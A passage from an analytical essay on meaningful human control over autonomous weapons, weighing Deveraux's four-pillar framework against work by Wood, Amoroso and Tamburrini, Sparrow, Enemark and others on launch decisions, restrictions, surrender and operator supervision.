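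The example of the launchers and civilian trucks raises the same difficulty. In the busier area, at the looser setting, 53% of strikes hit trucks. A commander who knew that figure and launched anyway would seem to meet Wood's conditions, but it would be odd to say that the weapon was extending the commander's will when it hit trucks the commander wanted to spare. Wood can reply that control comes in degrees, because he holds that tighter limits give more of it. But then the useful question about a launch is how much control someone had and over what, which the claim that humans are "always in control" does not answer.

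### Reasons the weapon can respond to

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offer a more demanding account. They build on a theory from the debate about free will, in which people control an action when it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. From this they derive two conditions for controlling an autonomous system:

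- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** It must always be possible to trace what the system does to at least one person, somewhere in the chain of design and operation, who properly understands its moral significance.

Both conditions allow designers to count as controlling a weapon, and neither requires anyone to press a button at the moment of attack. This would help Deveraux's case if autonomous weapons met both conditions. But Wood reports that Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven conclude that these weapons fail the tracking condition, because they cannot follow the reasoning that the law requires and are not flexible enough to adjust to everything that matters morally around them. A commander using LOCAAS, for example, would have had a reason to destroy a missile launcher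 but also a reason to wait if a family had taken shelter beside it, and the weapon could have responded only to the launcher.

Wood objects that people control many things that don't respond to moral reasons. He imagines setting his office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit on a day when a colleague with a medical condition is due to visit. A cleverer thermostat might detect that he is wearing a thick sweater and cool the room until it feels like 72 degrees to him, which could make the colleague ill. He thinks the thermostat is still under his control, even if he can change it only in the early morning, and that he is at fault for forgetting about the colleague. He adds that the law does not require weapons to respond to reasons.

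This is persuasive as long as he knew about the visit. But suppose the colleague turns up unannounced at noon, when nobody can change the setting. The person who chose the setting that morning has no control over whether the room harms this visitor. Refugees who walk into a kill box after launch are in the colleague's position.

So Wood seems right about situations that people foresaw, and Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven seem right about situations that change. There are several ways to deal with change. A weapon might be built to respond to some new reasons, like the drone that van Diggelen and colleagues describe, which would not fly low over civilians. A person might watch and supply the reasons that the weapon cannot respond to. Or people might use the weapon only where new reasons are unlikely to arise. The CAPTOR mine, for example, lay too deep to meet civilians, so its designers came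 about as close to controlling its strikes as designers can.

### What designers do not know

On land, designers usually know much less about where their weapon will strike. Deveraux suggests that future weapons could find enemy command posts by looking for tents that give off heavy radio emissions. An engineer could write such a target profile years before a war. But field hospitals and aid camps also have tents and radios, and only someone with current knowledge of the area can say whether there is one nearby. Even that person's knowledge may be out of date by the time the weapon arrives.

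In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, written for a group of experts that campaigns on robotic weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini make this objection to a former Dutch government position. Under the government's "wider loop" approach, commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini expect more from human control. They think it should stop a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, make it possible to hold somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent decides about people's lives.

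Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that planning gives people some control when a target is known beforehand and can be mapped with reasonable certainty, as with a bridge. Planning helps much less when a weapon searches for targets of opportunity. The state still owes civilians a duty of care during the search, but its agents can no longer influence what happens. The problem is worst for weapons that loiter, because the conditions that justified the launch may change while they are in the air. They note that the ICRC also found the "wider loop" an inadequate account of the control that the law requires.

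Their alternative ranks five arrangements from most to least human control:

1. A person selects the targets and starts every attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a person watches and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets by itself, following goals that people set when they planned or activated the mission.

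States would normally have to use one of the top two arrangements and would agree on exceptions by treaty. If people had chosen the target during planning, a person would only have to check that nothing important had changed and then approve the strike. A power to abort might be enough for systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, which defends people against incoming rockets. Amoroso and Tamburrini would never accept the fifth arrangement, the one Deveraux most needs to defend.

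They are right that planning is not enough where civilians may wander into the search area, but ruling it out everywhere goes too far. That exclusion would appear to cover CAPTOR, although requiring a person to approve each torpedo would add little. They themselves criticise stricter proposals for banning weapons whose lawfulness nobody had disputed. An exception for places where civilians cannot be present would fit their method, which makes the required level of control depend on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works.

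A weapon may also behave in ways its designers did not choose, even when that behavior follows from its design. Programmers cannot list every situation a weapon will meet, so they often train its software on examples and rely on it to generalize to other situations. Bellaby points out that the software becomes less reliable the more a situation differs from those examples, and that it can pick up biases from the data. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that researchers have repeatedly caused such software to make strange and serious errors that a human operator would easily notice.

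The rule against learning in the field does not solve this, because most of the learning may have happened in the factory. Testing helps if the weapon stops learning beforehand, because people can then measure how often it mistakes a truck for a launcher, even without understanding why. They can keep the number of mistakes low by choosing where to send it. This gives them real control over the rate of error, but not over which truck the weapon will hit.

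Deveraux recognises part of the problem. US policy calls for people to be able to explain what their systems do, and he doubts that this will always be feasible with modern machine learning. He suggests that policy may have to rely more on audits and accountability after the event. That might be the best option, but an audit after a strike shows who is responsible for it without giving anyone control over it, so on this point he is no longer arguing that people have control, only that they are responsible.

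Finally, "the designer" is usually many people. Suppose one team sets a low threshold for attacking because it expects an operator to check every match. Two years later, another team removes the data link to save money, assuming that the software is cautious. The weapon will now attack on weak evidence without an operator's check, although neither team decided that it should. An investigator could trace this result to both teams, but the tracing condition requires a person who understood it, and the investigator would not find one.

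A group can control something together, as a ship's crew does by sharing a plan and talking to one another. The people who design a weapon may work years apart for different companies, which makes such coordination harder. Someone with authority over the whole design could do much to fix this by checking that each team's assumptions still hold. The problem is less serious for responsibility, because Bellaby holds that responsibility does not diminish as more people share it, so each team could be fully to blame.

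### The freedom not to fire

All these objections would be weaker if designers could foresee everything and build a weapon that never broke the law. In *Programmed to Obey*, the international lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object even to that weapon, though they grant for the sake of argument that machines may obey the law of armed conflict better than soldiers do.

They define meaningful human control as the ability to intervene at some point while the weapon is engaging a target. This excludes design only because they chose a narrow definition to suit their question, so it is no evidence against Deveraux. They also concede that it is hard to say how a soldier who makes a lawful attack differs morally from people who program and deploy a weapon to make the same attack.

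They answer that the soldier can still decide not to fire. They retell a story that the philosopher Michael Walzer made famous, from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. Orwell saw a half-dressed enemy soldier running and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law would have allowed Orwell to shoot, but he no longer felt like it, because the man now looked like a fellow human being rather than a "Fascist".

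The law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never requires them to. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that autonomous weapons would turn this permission into something like a rule, by using all the force the law allows against every lawful target. They also think that human dignity depends partly on believing that one's fate is still open. Someone facing a programmed weapon cannot hope, as they could with a soldier, to be spared by a change of heart or even a whim.

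A designer could try to program mercy, for example with a rule to spare anyone who is not holding a gun. But Orwell responded to a detail that nobody would have thought to write a rule for. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that a weapon which imitated human restraint would weaken their case, though they point out that its restraint would be programmed too. They also accept that a large reduction in suffering might outweigh the value of choice.

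A soldier who is free to depart from the script and spare the man with the trousers is also free to shoot a prisoner. Shany and Shereshevsky avoid relying on compassion partly so that they need not weigh it against anger and fear, but anger and fear can also lead a soldier to choose badly. Distance already removes much of this freedom. An artillery crew firing at a position miles away never sees the individuals it might spare, and few people think that the crew violates anyone's dignity for that reason.

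Even so, the argument is right that designers, however much they foresee, cannot decide whether to attack a particular person. They can refuse to build the weapon, and a commander can refuse to launch it, but those decisions are about kinds of people and areas of ground. The lack of a decision about the particular target matters most when the targets are people, and much less when the target is an unoccupied radar or an incoming missile.

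### A loop that no weapon can leave

Deveraux wants the Pentagon to redefine "the loop" to mean all the considerations that go into designing and using a weapon. He says openly that this would preclude "the possibility of a weapon not being under human control", so no weapon could fail the standard, as with the broad reading of "in the loop".

A trained staff could send the weapon that hunts for tents with radios over a stretch of desert for an hour, after reconnaissance aircraft have watched the area for days. An untrained staff could send the same weapon over a valley full of aid camps for a week, without asking who is there. In both cases, humans designed the weapon, gave it a mission, and decided when and where to use it, so both launches are equally under human control by the new definition.

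This definition of control would also matter outside the Pentagon. The report that the UN's experts adopted in September 2026 requires both control and human judgment. A government that counted design as control could claim to have met the control requirement with any weapon it built, however it used it.

Deveraux has a reply, because his framework separates good use from bad by other means. Certification would rule out the untrained staff. The rules on authority could reserve the most controversial weapons for senior officers, such as division commanders. Restrictions could keep the weapon away from dense towns, or from wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones. A planning checklist would require the staff to state the flight path, the area, and how long the weapon may run without human contact. He could condemn the launch over the valley for lacking appropriate human judgment and still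 maintain that humans controlled the weapon.

This is a good reply, and it shows that his framework has substance. But it also shows that the framework doesn't need the claim about control. If he dropped the claim, the certificates, authorities and restrictions would remain and would rule out the same launches. Keeping it carries a risk, because officials who believe that every weapon is under control by definition may come to see the restrictions as optional.

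Deveraux's restrictions also forbid only a few things outright and let commanders judge the rest in context. He accepts that a unit about to be overrun needs less certainty about its targets. This may be reasonable, but it means that someone has to know what is in the target area, as well as follow a checklist, to tell good use from bad.

A better definition of "control" would exclude some launches. One could ask what the people involved knew at the last moment when any of them could still change what the weapon would do. They controlled the strike if they knew enough to say that the weapon would strike only what they had chosen. CAPTOR passes this test largely because of its designers. The launch over the desert passes because the staff had watched the ground and the weapon would be out only briefly. The launch over the valley fails, and better software would not change that unless it could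 tell an aid camp from a command post.

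## Deciding to launch

Once a weapon without a data link is launched, no one can change what it will do. If a weapon has a link, an enemy may jam it, so a careful commander would plan every launch as if it were the last chance to decide. Much then depends on who decides, what they know and what limits they set, which Deveraux covers under three of his four pillars: certification, authority and restrictions.

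### Who should be qualified

Deveraux doesn't think soldiers can treat autonomous weapons as just another munition and learn to use them on the job. Dropping bombs, firing rockets and firing mortars all differ, and he expects autonomous weapons to have their own peculiarities. He wants the Pentagon to make one organisation responsible for their doctrine and training. For the Army, he suggests one of the centres that already handle artillery and aviation. Trainees would study and then carry out simulated missions under evaluation, much as the Army's joint fires observers do now. Soldiers with separate training in AI would advise them.

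The idea that operators should be informed and qualified has wide support. At the UN talks in 2018, some delegations said that operators must know the weapon's characteristics, be sure that these suit the surroundings, and have reliable information. The US delegation said in 2021 that the relevant authorities should certify the people who use the weapons.

Deveraux describes a test for planners and operators, but not for the commander who approves the launch. A certified captain may therefore have to tell an uncertified colonel that a launch is a bad idea. The scheme works much better if the captain can refuse to endorse the plan, or at least put an objection on record. In some of the simulated missions, the right answer should also be not to launch, because trainees will learn to look for a way to launch if every exercise ends in a strike.

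Certificates can also go out of date. If a unit retrains a drone's software between missions, its operators may hold certificates for a weapon that now behaves differently.

### Reliable enough for what?

In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood gives a further reason to care about training. He argues that a weapon can be called reliable only for a given task, in a given place, and in the hands of a given user. A rifle that works well in a laboratory may jam in a sandy desert, but it will jam less often if a trained marine keeps clearing out the sand. The user may be a whole team. By Wood's count, replacing one rifleman with a robot takes at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, and each of them affects how well the robot works.

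Wood's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it into an area that has both, it may well destroy the civilian one. Wood says such missiles "predictably misbehave", and he blames the user, because the missile did what its designers built it to do.

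He is right that a commander can learn little from a laboratory score. In the earlier example of launchers and trucks, the same 1% error rate produced very different results in quiet and busy areas. But his approach requires users to know a lot about the weapon, including how it performs in snow glare or under thick foliage. If nobody has measured this, a manufacturer can easily blame every failure on the user by saying "it depends on the context". Commanders should be able to see test results from conditions like those they face, and should treat the absence of such results as a reason not to launch.

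In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood adds that armed forces may sometimes use even a very limited weapon if failure in a critical mission could lead to a much larger disaster. This is plausible when the user knows the weapon's limits. A commander can weigh the weapon's errors against losing a battle only with some idea of how often they happen, for example that it mistakes one lorry in ten for a launcher.

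### What the user must know

The user needs to know what the weapon confuses with its targets, how often, and whether anyone has changed its software since the tests. They also need to know why intelligence officers think the target is there, how old the information is, and whether the target could stop being military before the weapon arrives. Finally, they need to know who lives in the area, who travels through it and at what hours, and whether an event such as an evacuation is about to change this.

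No commander will ever know all of this, so missing information cannot always rule out a launch. One workable rule is to assume the worst realistic answer to each open question and check whether the launch is still justified. If it is, the missing information doesn't matter; otherwise, the commander should find out more or not launch.

A staff that doesn't know whether a road carries two civilian vehicles a night or twenty should plan for twenty. The launch may still be acceptable if the weapon attacks only tanks and tests show that it does not confuse them with cars or lorries. If the weapon attacks lorries, the launch probably isn't acceptable. The rule also allows for emergencies, because the staff can compare the worst case with the consequences of doing nothing. But the staff can't treat an absence of reports about civilians as evidence that there are none.

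### Can the weapon's choices be explained?

C. Anthony Pfaff, who directs the institute that published Deveraux's monograph, thinks the explainability that US policy requires is probably more important than accuracy for trusting AI in targeting. In a passage that Deveraux quotes, Pfaff argues that explanations let commanders assess risk and adjust their control measures as conditions change. For example, a commander who learns that a weapon recognises launchers mainly by engine heat will know that it might mistake a line of recently parked lorries for launchers, which the commander could not learn from an overall accuracy figure.

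Deveraux doubts that modern machine learning systems can always explain their outputs, and would rely on audits when they can't. Audits can help the next commander, but not the one who has to decide now whether to launch.

Wood is less troubled by opaque software. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, he points out that nobody can inspect how a combat dog or a human soldier makes decisions either, yet both can be very reliable. But a handler gets to know one dog over months of work, whereas a commander may be launching a drone for the first time. One dog's mistake also doesn't spread to other dogs, while a hundred drones with the same software may all make the same mistake on the same day.

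A commander can rely on a weapon's good record in place of an explanation when current conditions match those in which the weapon was used before. In new conditions the record is much weaker evidence, and an explanation would be most useful. A commander who has neither an explanation nor a good record from matching conditions should not launch where civilians may be present.

### How high the decision should sit

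Deveraux warns against reserving the decision to launch for the defence secretary or the commanders who run US forces across whole regions. He thinks that rule, though easy to write, would turn a tactical tool into a strategic weapon that units could seldom use. He would instead vary the required level of command by theatre and type of weapon, as the Army already does for long-range missiles and scatterable mines. Authority over weapons that operate deep in enemy territory would stay at division level or above, while brigades or even battalions could launch less controversial ones.

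Another argument for leaving the decision to lower-level commanders is that information gets old. If a request takes four hours to go up the chain of command and back, the approval is based on what was known four hours earlier, while the battalion may be watching the road. But a battalion under fire badly wants to launch, and it may not know that another headquarters has just let an aid convoy through. A higher headquarters usually has more lawyers and intelligence staff, and is in less immediate danger.

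How far a weapon travels into enemy territory is also a doubtful measure of how much care its launch needs. A weapon that hunts radars in an empty desert a hundred miles behind the front may endanger fewer civilians than one that hunts lorries near a village two miles away. Under the Canberra Working Group's principle, the level of authority depends on the danger to civilians, so the second launch would need approval from someone more senior than the first.

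A higher commander can also set conditions in advance and let the battalion decide within them. For instance, an order might forbid a launch if anyone has seen civilian vehicles on the road in the past hour. This would fit Deveraux's scheme, since he suggests that orders could tie authority to the time, the enemy situation or the phase of the operation.

### Restrictions, and why time matters

Deveraux accepts that the Pentagon could meet the most pressing international concerns by allowing these weapons to attack only easily recognised military targets, such as air defence systems and tracked vehicles. He rejects this restriction because it would make the weapons less useful, and prefers to rely mostly on his planning checklist. The staff would set limits on area and time, narrow the list of targets for each phase of the operation, and state why the situation calls for this weapon, such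 as poor communications, a lack of air support, or extreme danger to the unit.

Asking for a reason is a good idea because it makes the staff think about alternatives. But poor communications are also a reason for caution, because they may prevent anyone from calling the weapon off.

Limits on area work best when everything inside the boundary is military. Deveraux cites a 2018 US paper that describes a hypothetical autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex, and compares this to shelling the complex with artillery. Few places are so simple. If the area includes a stretch of road, for example, a family could drive into it.

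A time limit reduces the chance that civilians will arrive while the weapon is active. In an invented example, civilian vehicles enter the area at random, on average every two hours by day and every ten hours at night. If the weapon runs for a time *t* and the average gap between vehicles is *m*, the chance of at least one arrival is 1 − *e*^(−*t*/*m*).

| Time the weapon runs | Chance of a civilian vehicle by day | Chance at night |
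|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 22% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 18% |
| 4 hours | 86% | 33% |

A commander who wants to keep the chance at about 10% can run the weapon for 12 minutes by day or an hour at night. The right limit depends on the traffic, so a single limit for all missions would be too loose in some places and too strict in others.

Time limits matter most when civilian objects look like the target. On average, two civilian vehicles will enter the area in four daytime hours. If the weapon misidentifies 1% of them as targets, the chance of a wrong strike is only about 2%. But if the weapon is set to attack fuel tankers and a civilian tanker drives in, a strike is almost certain.

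### One mission through the pillars

Deveraux applies his pillars to several hypothetical missions. In one, loitering munitions monitor a main supply route that the enemy must use to bring up fuel and ammunition. Operators could set the munitions to attack whenever they detect three or more vehicles or identify a bulk fuel system, and to be active only at times that suit a friendly offensive. Operators could supervise them as needed, but the munitions could operate unsupervised if communications were poor or the route lay deep in enemy territory.

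Suppose families from a nearby town will flee along this road when the offensive starts, and the staff hasn't thought of it. Would applying the pillars reveal the mistake?

The planners are certified, and a good course would have taught them to ask about civilian traffic, but a certificate doesn't show that they asked this time. Because the route is deep in enemy territory, a division commander may have to approve the launch. The division might have intelligence about the town, or the commander might give the order little attention because it is the tenth of the day. The staff can also complete every item on the checklist truthfully, because none of the items Deveraux lists covers who else uses the road.

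The choice of target makes this worse. Three vehicles together may be a military convoy, but refugees also travel in groups. Suppose the daytime traffic in the table came in groups of four every eight hours, instead of one vehicle every two hours. The average number of vehicles would be the same, and the chance of meeting any of them in four hours would fall from 86% to 39%, but every group would match the munitions' target description. So the staff needs to know both how many civilians are travelling and how they group together.

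Deveraux raises a possible ban on attacking wheeled vehicles that look like civilian ones, which would have stopped the launch. An army would probably resist that ban here because it wants to hit supply lorries. The ban would allow another of his missions, an "aerial minefield" that attacks only armoured or tracked vehicles.

Deveraux could reply that his staff has to plan a lawful attack, and that the law already requires it to check for civilians as far as feasible. A competent staff with a good lawyer might well catch the mistake for that reason. But a checklist is meant to catch what competent people forget under pressure, so this one should include questions about who uses the road at these hours, how the staff knows, and how the offensive will change the traffic. With those questions added, a staff using the pillars would probably catch the mistake, which it might miss using them as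 Deveraux describes them.

### Radars, ships and people

Unlike a radar, a soldier can surrender or be wounded between launch and strike. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, argues that this makes autonomous weapons that target people much harder to use ethically, even if they can tell soldiers from civilians.

One difficulty is that the weapon has to recognise what people are doing as well as what they are. Sparrow suggests that a weapon might identify an enemy soldier as a human-sized heat signature within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. This might work on soldiers who are fighting, but it would also match a man who has just dropped his rifle at his feet or is lying unconscious beside it.

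The signs of surrender also vary between countries and types of unit, so recognising surrender means recognising an intention. Some soldiers pretend to surrender, and a weapon that spared everyone with raised hands would be easy to fool. Soldiers could raise their hands whenever it appeared and pick up their rifles when it left. Sparrow fears that if false surrender became common, armies would stop respecting surrender.

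The law partly resolves this by requiring a clear signal of surrender, so the weapon doesn't have to infer anyone's intentions. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood notes that even aircraft and ships have recognised signals, such as a pilot waggling the wings or a crew lowering the flag. He adds that some existing autonomous systems can already recognise surrender gestures, so Sparrow's 2015 doubts about perception are now less persuasive.

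Wood seems right about clear signals of surrender. Soldiers could still fake them, but a designer could accept being fooled sometimes and have the weapon spare anyone who gives the signal. The army would then lose some targets without killing anyone who had surrendered. Wounded soldiers are harder to protect because they may be unable to signal. Wood answers that a weapon's sensors limit where people may use it. The commander must therefore judge before launch whether the weapon is likely to encounter wounded soldiers it cannot recognise.

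How good would the weapon have to be? Sparrow describes three possible standards:

- It recognises surrender as well as soldiers actually do in the field.
- It does as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort.
- It is close to perfect.

He doesn't choose between the three standards. The lowest would reduce deaths if soldiers now do worse, but it lets an army with careless soldiers field a careless weapon. The highest might rule out a weapon that would spare more people than soldiers do. The middle one seems best for a commander, because an enemy who has surrendered is owed the same care whether a soldier or a machine approaches.

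According to Deveraux, Sparrow concedes that armed forces may ethically use weapons that cannot recognise surrender in roles where the question seldom arises. Sparrow also allows such weapons where their targets have little time to surrender between launch and impact, as in many attacks on radars, submarines and ships. These targets may have crews, but a missile that arrives within a minute gives them little chance to surrender, whoever or whatever guides it. A crew has far more time to surrender to a drone that circles for hours, but the drone may fail to recognise that they are doing so.

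### Should weapons that hunt people be barred?

The British campaign group Article 36 argued in a 2019 paper for banning autonomous weapons that target people. It doubted that software could apply concepts that depend on context, such as "direct participation in hostilities". It cited American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of men whose behaviour seemed to fit a pattern. Critics said that these strikes gave civilian men of military age less protection than other civilians, even though people reviewed every strike.

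One of its arguments applies to launch restrictions, because an army may try to make a weapon safe by clearing an area and controlling who enters. Anyone who remains may then have to show that they are not a target, even though the law presumes that people are civilians when there is doubt. A measure meant to protect civilians would then endanger an old man who could not leave or never heard the warning. Commanders should therefore rely on evidence that an area is empty, not on having told people to leave.

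A ban on targeting people would have precedents. States have prohibited exploding bullets and blinding lasers, and they treat mines aimed at people differently from other mines. Article 36 does not think such a ban would be enough, because weapons aimed at objects also kill the people in or near those objects.

A ban is probably hardest to justify for a weapon that clears an enemy trench within tight limits of area and time, an example Wood mentions in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. Artillery could lawfully shell the same trench, but it can't spare soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The autonomous weapon is better for the soldiers in the trench only if it can recognise such soldiers. If it can't, they would lose little from a ban. The case for a ban is stronger outside purely military positions, because the weapon must also tell soldiers from civilians,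 and the commander knows less about who it will encounter.

### Can trained users make force more discriminate?

Deptula thinks such restrictions would put lives at risk. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that experienced operators who know the law could use autonomous weapons to reduce civilian harm. More accurate weapons need less explosive. Software doesn't get tired, hungry or vengeful. An uncrewed aircraft can also stay over an area longer than a crewed one, which gives more time to check a target before attacking.

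Bain (2026), in *Just War Tradition and Ethical Frameworks*, cites Deptula for the view that humans have virtually no need to deliberate about ethics. That citation is rather unfair, since Deptula's case depends on skilled operators, suitable control measures and human oversight that designers build in.

Deptula's main concrete evidence comes from his command of the force that patrolled the no-fly zone over northern Iraq. The Iraqi military placed air defence weapons near legally protected sites because it knew the coalition would respect that protection. Deptula had his aircraft drop inert bombs, which contain no explosive. These bombs destroyed weapons he could not lawfully have attacked with explosive ones.

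This is good evidence that a trained commander with an accurate weapon can avoid much harm, but it is little evidence about autonomy, because people had chosen the targets and knew what was next to them. Deptula gives no figures on how often autonomous weapons have hit the wrong thing in combat. He also argues that the weapons are by definition not indiscriminate because they can select targets, but a weapon that can select targets could still select a civilian bus. He compares any accidental deaths with atrocities by Russia and Hamas, which is a very low standard, when the useful comparison is with the same trained force using its other weapons.

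His point about flying time is better, but it depends on how the weapon uses the time. Watching one suspected launcher for ten more minutes may reveal that it is a crane, while searching a road for ten more minutes will mostly bring more vehicles into view, including civilian ones.

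## Supervising the weapon and stopping it

Extra time over a target protects civilians only if someone uses it to check the target again. After activation, a person may have to approve each strike, may only be able to veto strikes that would otherwise go ahead, or may have no contact with the weapon. Enemark's 2023 evidence to a British parliamentary committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, calls approval a "green-light" arrangement and a veto a "red-light" one.

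Under US policy, a weapon that needs a person's approval for every strike is semi-autonomous, but many weapons, including the Patriot, can also strike without approval unless a person vetoes the strike.

### Approval, veto and no contact

If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval does not attack, while a weapon subject only to a veto does. In the busier area of the earlier invented example, with 4 missile launchers and 400 civilian trucks, the looser setting matched an average of 3.6 launchers and 4.0 trucks to the target profile. Suppose an operator sees a picture of every match and, given time to judge it, rejects 90% of the trucks and, by mistake, 5% of the launchers. The table gives the average number of vehicles hit if the operator has time to judge every match before the deadline, and if there is time for only 70%.

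| Arrangement | Launchers hit, time for all | Trucks hit, time for all | Launchers hit, time for 70% | Trucks hit, time for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 3.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Veto | 3.4 | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| No contact | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

If the operator has time to examine every match, requiring the operator's approval leads to the same strikes as giving the operator a veto. When time runs short, the weapon strikes unexamined matches under a veto but not under approval. Approval then spares about 1.2 more trucks than a veto but lets 1.1 more launchers escape. A jammed link has the same effect as running out of time, so a veto protects civilians least when the operator is overloaded or the enemy is jamming.

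An operator who looks at a match can use knowledge that the software lacks. In Enemark's example, software can detect an object with the size and shape of a rifle, but a person can also judge who is carrying it and why. People may also see through camouflage. In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, says that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the enemy camouflages them. An operator can spot the missed targets only by watching the whole video feed, because they never appear as matches.

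Approval requires a link that can carry pictures and a trained person who is free at the right moment. The enemy may jam or trace the link, and the target may drive away while the person looks at the pictures.

An operator needs the same pictures to use a veto sensibly, and somebody has to keep watching even when nothing happens for hours. But with a veto, the weapon doesn't have to wait for the operator. This matters most against incoming missiles, when a few seconds of hesitation may kill the people the crew is defending.

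A weapon that has no contact with its users after launch needs no operator from then on and has no link to jam. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, give the example of the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli drone that hunts radars, which can search for up to nine hours. Enemark notes that the Harpy stays within set limits of time and area, but that its users apparently can't always call it off if people come close to the radar. At the daytime traffic rate in the earlier example, one civilian vehicle every two hours on average, the chance of at least one arriving in nine hours is about 99%, although only people near the radar would be in danger.

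### How many supervisors a weapon needs

Work's argument that 40 submunitions would need 40 supervisors holds for weapons that attack within seconds, but the number of supervisors needed depends on how quickly matches arrive. If the weapons produce *r* matches a minute and a person needs *t* minutes to judge each one, the work requires about *r* × *t* operators. In the truck example, the weapons produce 7.6 matches in the whole search, which is about 15 minutes' work for one operator at two minutes per match.

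So the number of operators needed depends on how many matches need a decision at the same moment, and having many weapons in the air doesn't always require many operators. A swarm searching a quiet desert might need one operator, while a single battery under a heavy missile raid might need more than any army could provide.

A person can also supervise a group of submunitions together instead of each one separately. Work himself says that designers can include points at which a person reviews the weapon's status and chooses to stop it, let it continue or change the plan. A bomb that carries 40 submunitions could have one such point just before it releases them, if it had a communications link. One operator could then check the column of vehicles and approve the whole release. Amoroso and Tamburrini would probably accept this, because they treat a salvo of munitions with an order as precise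 as "Destroy that specific line of enemy tanks" as fully under human control, even though each munition picks its own tank. Work's example is therefore a good objection to requiring a person for every impact, but a weak objection to requiring a fresh human decision about every group of targets.

Some weapons act too fast for a person to take even one last look. A reply to Work is that armed forces can confine these weapons to safer settings. Enemark would tolerate less human control in "low-clutter" environments, including most air and sea areas, because they contain few civilians or friendly forces and sensors can recognise targets there more easily. He adds that the weapon must stay in such an environment, or its users must be able to remove it quickly if the environment becomes cluttered.

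A weapon without a link has difficulty meeting this second condition because nobody can order it to leave. It would need either a very short mission or software that can detect the change and shut it down. Confinement also has a military disadvantage. Armies want unsupervised weapons largely because enemies jam radio links, and much of the jamming happens on land, near towns and roads. A rule that kept these weapons at sea or in deserts would therefore deny them to some of the units that most want them. That loss is real, but it does not make those units any better able to tell who is on the road.

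### Matching supervision to the use

If no single level of supervision suits every weapon, somebody has to decide which level suits each use. Amoroso and Tamburrini would have a person select the targets by default, and would write each exception as an if-then rule. The "if" part would describe what the weapon attacks, where it attacks and how it works, and the "then" part would set the least supervision allowed.

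A human veto would be enough only for rocket defences and similar systems. For a weapon that attacks people or crewed vehicles, states might allow software to select the target and a person to approve it, but only in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert. The person would still need to check whether anyone had surrendered or was too badly wounded to fight. Loitering, learned software and swarming would be reasons for stricter control, because they make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict.

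The two authors support their caution with the history of the Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets in an area its user has marked out. An earlier version could work only this way. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow that, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser. This shows that a major user of such weapons has found human selection worth paying for, though not that every war needs it, since the campaign in Afghanistan was largely against fighters who lived among civilians.

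In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025), writing as a US Army colonel, sorts drones into three grades, and his terms differ from the Pentagon's. A "human-supervised" drone needs human approval for every engagement, which is much stricter than a veto. Bell prefers this grade because it carries the lowest risk. A "semi-autonomous" drone may attack within limits that people have set in its software, while they keep watch. A "fully autonomous" drone selects and attacks targets without further human input, and Bell would presume against using one except under strictly defined conditions.

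How closely people should supervise an autonomous weapon depends on the kind of war, the surroundings and the target. Bell thinks a large war between armies may justify more autonomy than counterterrorism does, because soldiers are easier to tell from civilians. Weapons need closer supervision in towns than in deserts or on open seas.

The difference between the two schemes is clearest when the link fails. In Deveraux's example, loitering munitions watch a supply route and attack lorries. Amoroso and Tamburrini would want a person to choose the targets, since the weapons loiter, the lorries have drivers and civilians may use the road. If jamming made that impossible, the munitions would have to hold their fire. Bell would normally require this too, but would allow some attacks during jamming if commanders had studied and approved that exact situation before launch. The munitions would need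 tight limits on area and time, and a fail-safe that sent them home or switched them off.

Bell's exception is sensible in principle, but the enemy controls when it applies. Against an army that jams constantly, the munitions would operate mostly under the rules for lost contact and rarely under the grade that Bell prefers. If a launch is acceptable only with a working link, the weapon should return when the link fails, whatever contingencies the staff has approved.

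Enemark sees a related danger in weapons that let a person hand over control by flicking a switch. He considers human control over such a weapon less meaningful because the temptation to flick the switch will be strong under pressure. Crews of air defence systems do need a switch, though, because a raid can move too fast for them to respond themselves. The US Navy partly deals with this by having people decide what the switch will do while they still have time to think. According to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019), a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors on each Aegis ship reviews the coming mission before deployment and prepares packages of automatic behaviour. The captain then only has to judge when to activate one.

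### Why people defer to machines

All these schemes assume that a supervisor will notice a bad strike and stop it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should prompt doubt, makes this less likely. An operator may follow wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a truck because the screen labels it a launcher. The operator may also miss a problem by taking the lack of a warning to mean that all is well.

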